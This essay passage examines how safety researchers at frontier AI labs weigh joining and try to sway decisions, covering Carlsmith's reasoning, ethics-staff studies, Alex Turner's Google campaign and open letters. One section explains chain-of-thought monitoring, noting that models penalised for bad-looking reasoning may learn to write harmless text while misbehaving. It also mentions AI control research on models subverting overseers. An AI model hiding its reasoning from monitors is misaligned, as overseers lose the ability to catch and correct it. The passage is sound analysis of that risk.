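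Tim separates the logics by place, which the researchers call segmenting. In the office he models losses and sets prices. He then puts on a tie and walks to the trading floor, where he chats with rivals and hides his calculations behind a privacy screen. He also uses one logic where the other normally applies, which they call bridging. For example, he takes a small share of a tornado deal that has earned nothing for four years, because the broker has helped him before. The favour costs his firm a little. Gossip from the trading floor also improves his pricing. When another broker's reaction shows that his price for a flood deal is far from everyone else's, he has his analyst recheck the figures.

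Demarcating helps keep bridging from going too far. At a weekly review, colleagues challenge an underwriter who took more of a Mexican catastrophe deal, partly on a broker's assurances and partly because a rival seemed interested. He cannot justify the decision commercially, and his boss keeps him behind to talk privately.

An evaluator at a lab could work in a similar way. She might agree with other scientists on what a test result means before discussing dates with the launch team. If customers complained about an agent that deletes files, she might use those complaints to choose her next safety test, and this would also improve the product. A regular review could then check whether she had started choosing tests only because customers would like the results.

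Smets and colleagues attribute the low level of conflict among reinsurance underwriters at Lloyd's partly to the large number of small, repeated decisions. An underwriter who grants a favour today can refuse one tomorrow, so no single deal matters much. A frontier lab, by contrast, launches few major models, and caution at the next launch cannot undo an accident caused by the last. Their account therefore fits an alignment researcher's daily work better than an evaluator's decision about whether a dangerous model is ready to launch.

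The rules at Lloyd's were also loose. The researchers expect sharper conflict where demands are written down and enforced centrally, as they are meant to be under a safety framework. A framework could therefore make disagreements harder to smooth over, but it may also settle them if it makes clear whose demand takes priority.

Tim's colleagues in the office pulled him back towards profit. Safety staff already have managers and investors to remind them of the market, so they need something that pulls them towards safety. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. These precautions are sensible, but only he enforces them.

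### The argument for working inside

Safety staff who defend their jobs in public usually defend a form of combination. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI anyway.
2. Research on making it safe needs frontier models and compute.
3. Cautious people inside a lab change what it builds.
4. The good they do exceeds the help they give to the race.

If all four are true, a cautious person does more good than harm by working at a lab. This alone does not mean the person should take the job, because another job might do even more good. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

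His testimony is unusually detailed and does not promote his employer. He had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and joined Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he believes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He showed the post to both employers' communications staff and published it before his first day at Anthropic, so it is good evidence of why someone joins a lab but not of what he achieved there.

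### Whether someone will build it anyway

Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so instead.

Critics object that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because if each lab continues on the assumption that the others will, they may all continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back. A lab that followed the policy it wanted everyone to follow would stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers seem determined to go ahead even if the rest agree to stop, so a careful lab's restraint would not influence them. That is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against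 an enforced agreement that also binds the reckless developers, and Carlsmith supports the right kind of agreement.

The word "anyway" also leaves the timing open. If one lab's withdrawal delayed superintelligence by a year, someone would still build it, but the world would have another year to prepare. The premise helps the case for lab work only if withdrawal would change the date very little. Sun's interviews are relevant here. She listed a belief in technological inevitability among researchers' motives, which shows that the premise is popular but not that it is correct. She also said that very few people have the ability to build frontier AI, so the work could slow if many of them refused to do it, even if one person's refusal would make no difference.

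Some critics conclude that people who fear AI should work outside the labs on laws and treaties to restrain them. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but points out that most proposals for it are meant to buy time for safety research, which someone then has to do. He also argues that labs can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger, though they have strong incentives to resist being restrained.

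Individuals often apply the same reasoning to their own jobs, arguing that if they decline, the lab will hire someone else. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers this a weak excuse for harmful work. An offer is evidence that the candidate would do the job better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit increases the total work done.

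Replaceability also reduces the good that a recruit can claim, so using it to dismiss the harm while taking credit for all the good is inconsistent. In a hypothetical example, a candidate would do 100 units of good through safety research and 40 units of harm by making the lab's products more competitive. The next person on the list would do 90 units of good and 36 of harm. By accepting, the candidate adds only 10 units of good and 4 of harm, a 90% reduction in both.

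The calculation changes if the two candidates differ in caution as well as skill. If the next hire would do equally good research but never object to a dangerous launch, most of the first candidate's value would come from speaking up in a few arguments. Researchers may also have become easier to replace since August 2024, when 80,000 Hours last substantially updated its advice, because applications to the MATS training programme have risen steeply. But a larger number of applicants does not show that the next one is as good.

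### Whether safety research needs a lab

80,000 Hours notes that staff at a frontier lab may have stronger models, more compute, better experimental tools and better-informed collaborators than researchers elsewhere. Some tasks also hardly exist outside the labs. For example, a philosopher at a university can publish advice on how Claude should behave, but Anthropic decides what goes into the document that guides Claude's behavior.

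But important safety research has also started outside the labs. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers, and the labs took it up later. METR and Apollo Research also work outside the labs, and theoretical work on alignment needs little compute. Researchers can therefore do useful safety work without a lab job, and a lab job doesn't guarantee better access to models, because access varies so much within companies.

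Defenders of lab work can reply that a safety method does no good until the people training a model use it. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment research for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that working out what safety work to do was less of a challenge than implementing it within the competing constraints of a frontier company. Shah leads a team that does this, so he may overrate its difficulty. If he is right, though, outsiders' main disadvantage is that they are poorly placed to get a method adopted, and giving them access to models would not solve that.

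A job that only insiders can do may still fail to address the main danger, as Carlsmith acknowledges about his own role. He gives some weight to the argument that it is easy to write instructions forbidding an AI from taking over the world, and that the hard part is building an AI that obeys them. If so, better instructions would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but he still considered the work worth trying.

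### Whether cautious people change what a lab builds

Even advocates of working in labs make modest claims about what staff can change from inside. 80,000 Hours advises against making influence over a company's culture or decisions a major reason for joining, and warns that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often achieve nothing or backfire. It does give an encouraging example of influence between companies, in which Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. Another of its pages, *What should you do next?*, credits OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities with obtaining "meaningful clarifications and commitments". Neither example shows staff stopping a profitable launch.

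The most serious objection is that staff may have influence only when caution costs the company little money. Carlsmith lists useful things a lab could do, such as publishing alignment research, demonstrating frightening behaviour in models and supporting regulation, but he is wary of any case for lab work that relies on Anthropic doing them at significant commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

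In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, described when he would stop if he ran an AI company. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it wanted to, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, including whether it would create support for regulation or merely invite ridicule. This is a reasonable way to think about politics but a poor commitment, because the evidence will most likely be unclear and a company that prefers to continue can always predict that a pause would fail.

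Pay may weaken staff influence further. In the same discussion, a reader argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and the most power. He planned to accept his shares, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and family, and to reconsider later. He also pointed out that if safety staff alone were expected to refuse shares, their jobs would pay much less than jobs improving capabilities, and able researchers who cared about money would choose the latter. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this.

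Another Anthropic employee replied that equity was a tiny part of their bias compared with pressures such as their social surroundings and the wish to keep a stable, high-status job. A reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee's defence also concedes a bias from colleagues and status, which would remain even if the company paid everyone in cash.

Charitable giving does not remove the conflict either. An employee in the discussion said that Anthropic matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their equity. At that rate, $1 million of pledged shares can yield $4 million for charity, so a generous employee has an unselfish reason to want the shares to rise. But one participant saw an advantage in holding shares, because a researcher who asks colleagues to accept a costly delay may be more persuasive if he or she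 will lose money too.

Where cautious people choose to work also complicates the argument for working inside. If they change what a lab builds, they should be most valuable at the lab that has the fewest of them, but many prefer Anthropic, which already has a high concentration. Carlsmith acknowledges that this can encourage groupthink and expose the field to the failings of one company. He thinks his particular job is better done there and that having many like-minded colleagues has benefits, but otherwise he accepts these drawbacks. People also do not always stay where they trained. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has mentored about 50 researchers, and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought that seven were doing important work at frontier companies and several more held important government or regulatory roles.

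### Whether the good exceeds the help to the race

Safety research can speed up development of the technology it is meant to make safe. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which 80,000 Hours accepts arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, but admits that experts disagree about which research does.

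80,000 Hours offered some reassurance in its 2024 advice. It thought that training larger models contributed most to dangerous acceleration, and that refining a model after its initial training contributed less. This distinction is less reassuring now because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the initial training. Alignment researchers often work on that same stage, so their methods may now be closer to the source of new capabilities than they were then.

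Safety staff also lend a company their reputation, because outsiders may trust a lab more when people worried about AI risk choose to work there. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic and saying that he would not feel obliged to defend its conduct. But he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than joining some of its competitors, and readers can reasonably treat that as a partial endorsement.

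Some argue that faster progress is not always harmful. If developers paused while factories kept making chips, they could later use the stockpile to advance very quickly, leaving less time to study models just short of the dangerous level. A particularly responsible lab might also reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones. 80,000 Hours mentions both possibilities, but notes that the second depends on such a lab existing.

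Carlsmith judges that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about an AI industry without it. He recognises that this comparison is weakened by the possibility that, without Anthropic, some of its staff might be making other labs safer or strengthening independent research. He is less certain of his judgement than he would like to be, but he does not think his decision to work there depends on it. A person can do good work in a harmful organisation, and he believes that some safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic are doing so.

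This makes the argument more robust, but the answer depends on very small quantities. Suppose a researcher's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by two in a million but also raises it by one in a million by helping the lab move faster. The researcher does good on balance, but would do net harm if the true harm were three times the estimate. Nobody can currently measure either effect that precisely, so people tend to rely on their general view of the company.

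Carlsmith named Evan Hubinger as someone who was right to work at Anthropic. Hubinger's later warning about the lack of a plan is consistent with this, because someone who accepts all four premises can think the company is unprepared and stay for that reason. Jacob Coxon, who left, rejected that reasoning.

### Evidence that would test the argument

Whether someone will build powerful AI anyway depends partly on how rivals behave, which researchers can study. They could examine whether other developers slowed down, carried on or sped up when OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in 2026. But a short pause is a weak test, because rivals had little reason to think it would last. Researchers could also, in principle, measure how easily a safety researcher can be replaced. Labs know how long a safety post stayed empty after a candidate declined it and how well the eventual recruit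 performed, but they have no obvious reason to publish this.

The claim that safety research needs a lab is probably the easiest to test. Researchers could list the safety methods used in current models and trace where each began, what access its inventors had and how long the labs took to adopt it. If methods from outside reach products as often and as quickly as those from inside, the case for joining a lab is weaker.

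To measure the influence of cautious staff, researchers would need a record of the staff's objections, including private ones, along with the outcomes and what the company gave up in each concession. The last item matters because managers may readily grant requests that don't require them to give anything up. Researchers could also compare a lab's decisions before and after a large group of safety staff left, though other things at the company would also have changed.

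Data could also show how much particular safety techniques improve a model's abilities or sales, which would narrow the dispute about whether safety staff help the race more than they reduce its dangers. But part of that dispute concerns values, and no measurement can determine how much extinction risk an earlier cure for a disease would justify, or whether it is morally acceptable to work for a company you believe a wiser world would not allow to operate.

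## How safety staff try to influence decisions from within

People who argue for working inside a lab assume that cautious staff can change what it builds, but few of these staff can stop a launch themselves. An evaluator who wants three more weeks usually has to persuade someone who can delay the launch but has good reasons not to. Researchers who study organisations call some people in this position "tempered radicals" and much of what they do "issue selling".

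### Tempered radicals and issue selling

Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully introduced the term "tempered radical" in 1995 for someone committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. Colleagues may suspect such a person of disloyalty, while friends outside may suspect them of selling out. The term seems to fit Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic despite thinking its plans inadequate. It does not apply to safety researchers whose managers share all their worries and act on them.

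Issue selling, an idea Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed in 1993, means getting senior managers to attend to a problem through how it is framed, timed and backed. Managers can't attend to everything, so they may overlook a serious problem if a minor one is presented better. A sales manager who wants the board to notice a new market is also selling an issue, so issue sellers need not be radicals.

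Suppose an evaluator has not finished testing a new model. If her manager asks for the results and she reports them with the gaps marked, she is giving ordinary professional advice, and she has done her duty once the manager understands it. If she waits until a customer complains about a similar fault, brings a respected engineer to the meeting and explains the consequences of a repeat, she is selling an issue. If the company tells a regulator that she finished the tests, and she reports that this is false, she is a whistleblower. Unlike whistleblowers, issue sellers often have no wrongdoing to allege, because the managers have broken no rule and just have other priorities.

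### What studies of technology-ethics staff found

The closest research concerns people whose job is to make technology companies' products fairer or less harmful. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed of these studies, draws on interviews with 25 of the more than 150 people contacted, and on about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff, while four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Many people declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may miss those with the most to lose.

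Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly but struggled with the launch schedule. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for fairness tests. A former engineer said that no vice president would back the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious recommendation would cause a delay. Ethics staff who joined projects at the design stage had better experiences.

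Companies also rewarded what they could count, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's group looked for evidence that harm from the platform would cost the company more than slowing the platform down would, but he saw none that was convincing enough while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, and he could not find out which projects others had already tried. Each reorganisation can undo months of work for ethics staff who rely on personal relationships.

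Staff who objected had little formal authority and took on the risk personally. An interviewee the researchers call Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

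Managers may not notice any of this. A director at one large company told the researchers that the company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers at big technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. The sample was tiny and made up of personal contacts, but the replies fit what the ethics staff described.

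Other studies report similar findings. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd drew on interviews with Silicon Valley's "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics in their firms. According to Ali and colleagues, Metcalf, Moss and boyd identified three logics that conflict with this work: technological solutionism (every problem has a technical fix), meritocracy (the talented people in charge can be trusted to find it) and market fundamentalism (the company should do what the market rewards). In 2021 Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues published interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They found that companies tended to act on ethical problems only under outside pressure, and that it was often unclear who was accountable.

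Also in 2021, Richmond Wong interviewed user experience designers at large American technology companies and observed their meetups. The designers tried to change their companies' values, but they argued in terms the companies already accepted, such as business value. Wong called these methods "soft resistance". This approach could get the designers' concerns heard without changing what the companies counted as a good reason.

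### How far the findings apply to frontier labs

The finding about launch pressure probably carries over best to frontier labs, which also compete to release products. Evaluators who need a trained model to test have to start late in development. The problem with metrics may be worse for safety staff, because much of frontier safety concerns events that have never happened, while ethics staff can at least compare how a product performs for different groups of users.

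Safety staff probably have more authority than ethics staff, however. Most interviewees in the 2023 study described no formal ethics review, whereas a lab's safety framework ties certain test results to certain safeguards. At a lab founded to make AI safe, safety staff can also make a stronger case that their work is part of the company's purpose. And alignment researchers are often experts in the same models as the people they need to persuade, while many ethics staff came from the social sciences or humanities.

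Personal risk is harder to compare. A specialist with scarce skills can easily find another job, but leaving may mean losing valuable shares and access to the most advanced models. The interviews also took place before the labs' recent growth in size and value. They identify obstacles to look for, but don't measure how common each one is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The tactics and their costs

One of the ethics staff, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Presenting a danger as a product quality problem works because everyone at the company already wants a better product. An AI agent that deletes customers' files, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. But this argument covers only dangers that customers care about. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon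 works well for almost everyone who pays for it, and a team that has always justified its tests by customer satisfaction will struggle to explain why it should test for that danger.

Safety staff can present some harms to outsiders as legal risks, because outsiders can sue. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to support the request. But the lawyers may then decide the question, and they may answer that the conduct is legal or that staff should stop putting their worries in writing. Managers may also weigh the legal risk against other business risks, such as offending a powerful customer.

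Staff can also measure the problem, which gives managers a figure to compare with a sales forecast. But measurement takes time, especially for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes files in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator must watch it complete about 3,000 tasks without a deletion. If managers launch by default unless staff have produced a figure, requiring one favours launching. Engineers can also treat a measurement as a target. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, but there was no clear answer.

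Staff who write the policy can make their case before a particular launch is at stake. Managers may accept a rule about future models more readily than a delay to the one they are about to sell, and a junior evaluator can then cite the rule. But anyone with the power to rewrite the policy can remove that protection. Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons, and the company dropped that pledge in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

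A sign-off at launch is stronger, because the launch team needs the evaluator's agreement. At a few of the companies in the 2023 study, an assessment at the start of a project could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and the interviewees who described this mostly liked it. But a sign-off concentrates pressure on the person responsible for it, who may be too junior to withstand it. Frequent refusals may lead teams to describe their products as less sensitive than they are, while an evaluator who never refuses does little more than give the company a signature to show regulators.

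Safety staff who lack authority can recruit a senior ally who has it. Dave used to find out who had influence on a product team and make sure those people were in the room when he presented his results. This can work quickly, but it depends on one person's willingness to use their influence, and it fails if that person changes jobs or cares more about something else.

Publishing research can also change what other companies do. If all the leading labs report results from the same safety test, a lab that skips it has to explain why, and the cost of testing no longer puts one lab at a disadvantage. Researchers need their employer's permission to publish, however, and they need to talk to people at rival firms, contact that can look like disloyalty or a breach of confidentiality.

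### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried several of these tactics in 2026 to stop Google from letting the US military use its AI without firm limits. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he traces the campaign to January, when federal officers killed at least two people. He objected to Google's selling cloud services to the parts of the Department of Homeland Security involved. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

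Turner says he doubted that a petition or even 100 resignations would move Google, but concluded that a few people it could hardly replace might. So he focused on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and had recently criticised mass surveillance.

In late February Turner posted a warning in an internal discussion channel, then privately asked people who had reacted to it with a heart to sign an appeal to Dean. By his count about 250 did, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* put the number at over 100. He also looked for allies outside the company. At a conference, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed on stage to push his organisation to issue a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion,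 and promised to poll its members. According to Turner, neither the statement nor the poll followed.

In March, Turner persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. This may have had some effect. Turner cites a New York Times report that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already dropped a military project in 2018 after staff protests. Meanwhile, he says, senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo arguing that it would. In Transformer, an unnamed DeepMind researcher described the same assurances, though this may not be independent confirmation.

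Turner spent holiday time writing a 25-page proposal so that a sympathetic executive would have something specific to ask for. He later published a general version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Its two main rules are that the company's AI must not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and must not use bulk data to profile people whom investigators have not already identified for a specific reason. The rules allow missile defence, logistics and the analysis of named suspects.

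A review body would check contracts against these rules. Its design shows how much Turner was trying to make the proposal acceptable to people who would dislike it:

- The chief scientist would appoint seven members: four from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments and one independent expert.
- Most contracts would go ahead without prior review. For the rest, the body would have ten working days, with one possible extension of ten more.
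- The body could not block a contract. If the chief executive overruled its findings, an annual report would tell all AI staff how often this had happened.
- Anyone who wanted to change or abolish the body would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose its outstanding findings.

Turner also recast the ethical case as a legal one. In the proposal, he cited a 2026 appeal ruling that upheld a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor for harm arising from services it provided under government direction. He conceded that no court has held an AI provider liable on similar grounds, but argued that a record of careful review would help Google defend itself. He included some provisions he expected to bargain away, such as a route for the body to appeal to the board.

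Dean met Turner for lunch on 17 March. Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but says Dean did not take up the idea. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign if Google signed. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months. Turner went back to the senior staff, explained that Google might sign sooner and offered to fly to London. He says they never gave him an assessment.

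Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), while more than 600 employees were asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night. He left the company on 9 June without another job.

### Google's position and what the campaign achieved

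Google's contract with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports cited in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Under the contract, the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. According to Transformer, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote on X that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses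 might weaken that assurance.

Google told Reuters that providing access to its commercial models under industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told the Washington Examiner that it helps government agencies in areas including logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Nolan reported that an internal memo said Google "proudly" works with the military. Google later told the BBC that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

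These statements do not address Turner's complaint that nobody senior assessed his proposal. His account of the private exchanges is also one-sided, although he gives dates and concedes points that weaken his case, including that Google sometimes refuses military work on ethical grounds. According to The Next Web, news broke on the day Google confirmed the contract that it had withdrawn from a Pentagon drone-swarm project. Turner took this as a sign that an internal ethics review could have some influence.

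Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. That inference is weak, since Pichai might have let Dean go, or the Pentagon might have rejected any limit Dean obtained. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, so the proposal could have succeeded only by leading Google to walk away. Because the proposal presents ethics as risk management, Google could reply that walking away was also a business risk, as Anthropic had just discovered.

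Better framing probably could not have saved the campaign. Rivals had already accepted similar terms. A former employee who had resigned over the 2018 project told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Turner's design also depended on the chief scientist, a weakness that could have been predicted from the ethics studies. In August 2026 Dean left to form a start-up, and Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google said the two moves were unconnected. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information linked it to the contract. Others left over Google's military work. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns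 in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) describes one such case, a research engineer who resigned in October.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Turner argued that the contract also mattered for catastrophic risk. He expected that if the models ran on an isolated military network, nobody with the right training would read their written reasoning for signs of deception. Other safety researchers had been trying to keep this reasoning useful for that kind of monitoring.

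A reasoning model works through a problem in text called its chain of thought. A person or a second AI model can read this text and may catch the reasoning model planning to cheat on a task before it does so. A model is monitorable to the extent that its text reveals such plans. Developers can lose this property by accident. If they penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to write harmless-looking text and misbehave anyway. They may also adopt designs in which a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

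In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It described models' readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for monitoring and recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that two of them were the paper's lead authors and that they started it before joining OpenAI. The work therefore began outside one of the companies it was later used to influence.

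A norm shared by all the labs could help them out of a prisoner's dilemma. If an unreadable design made a model 10% cheaper to run, a lab that rejected it alone would lose out to its rivals, but no lab would if all of them rejected it. The labs would still need a way to detect secret violations, and a published measure of monitorability is a first step toward that.

After joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni worked on commitments between companies to prevent the loss of monitorability. According to the three researchers, he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. As some public evidence of senior support, the researchers quote Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, as wanting "to prevent a race into unmonitorable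 architectures".

That support did not protect the researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for reasons the two sides dispute. In their letter the researchers defend their own conduct, so it is weak evidence of exactly what the executives had approved, but better evidence of the risk this tactic poses to staff. Balesni could not negotiate commitments between companies without talking to outsiders, and an employee who relies on informal approval has little proof of it when managers later question those conversations.

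The work had not yet achieved its goal. Tomek Korbak and colleagues write that frontier models are becoming less monitorable, and that Korbak had been investigating a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's own Astra-class models. They name no company that has made a binding commitment. They also say that a press leak about supposed new, less monitorable designs undermined their efforts to agree on limits.

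The monitorability researchers still got further with executives than Turner did, probably because they were asking for something different. Readable reasoning helps a lab find faults in its own models, and in 2025 most labs could promise to protect it without giving up a sale. Turner was asking Google to refuse a powerful customer that had just punished a rival for refusing. The researchers would face a comparable test if a lab had a more capable but unreadable model ready to launch. They also asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, because staff can hardly agree on a norm with other companies without knowing whom they may talk to.

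## Letters, unions and public dissent by current staff

Alex Turner's campaign at Google depended largely on one executive, and the OpenAI researchers who worked on readable reasoning relied on informal approval from a few executives. Staff can also act together to pressure a company, through an open letter or a union. The economist Albert Hirschman used the word "voice" for trying to change an organisation by objecting, whether in private or in public. Voice is individual when an evaluator asks her manager for three more weeks, and collective when 300 colleagues sign a letter making the same request.

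### What numbers add to an objection

Staff who object together each run a smaller risk of dismissal than someone who objects alone. If a lab is willing to lose 20 researchers over a dispute, it can dismiss a lone objector. But if 400 people object and it dismisses 20 of them at random, each has a 5% chance of losing their job. Employers don't choose at random, so organisers still take a larger risk than people who sign later. In 2024, current and former lab staff asked for better protection in the "Right to Warn" letter.

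Numbers also show how widely staff hold a view. A manager who hears one complaint can't tell how many others share it, and colleagues who agree may keep quiet because each thinks the others don't. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees applied this reasoning across companies in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know" where the others stand, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the number of signers grew from just over 200 to nearly a thousand. Executives at both companies still accepted Pentagon contracts.

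Managers may know that many staff object and still do nothing. In a 2016 review of research on activism aimed at organisations, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta compared activists inside an organisation with those outside it. Employees know how their company works and whom to approach, but they also depend on it for a living, which makes them easier to punish than outside campaigners. Scarce skills change this balance because the company also depends on the employees who have them. In AI, such skills are extremely scarce. Competition in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

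OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much leverage employees can gain by threatening to quit together. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, about 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. But they were demanding the return of a popular boss, and many had valuable shares to protect. Threatening to leave over safety would be harder, since they might have to give up those shares.

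Leverage also varies between jobs. A lab may be able to replace an evaluator even if it can't replace the designer of its training runs, so safety staff gain a good deal if the people who build the models sign a letter with them.

### Pacing the Frontier

Many safety researchers at AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of competing labs published on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signers feared that it could make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition would stop any one company or country from slowing down alone.

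They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

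The number of signatures rose quickly. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on 28 July, has 1,134, and the statement's own page later showed 1,171. The commentator Mowshowitz gave 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* a day after publication, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave 1,324 in early August. The table's signature counts come from the 28 July copy. Its last column comes from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask counted names that evening, when there were slightly more, and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

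| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |

Trask's figure for Google probably overstates support at Google DeepMind. He seems to have divided the number of Google signers by DeepMind's staff alone, but some signers work elsewhere in Google, including a security chief at Google Cloud. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Some may have disagreed with the statement. Others may not have heard of it, since it had been public for less than a day, or may avoid petitions.

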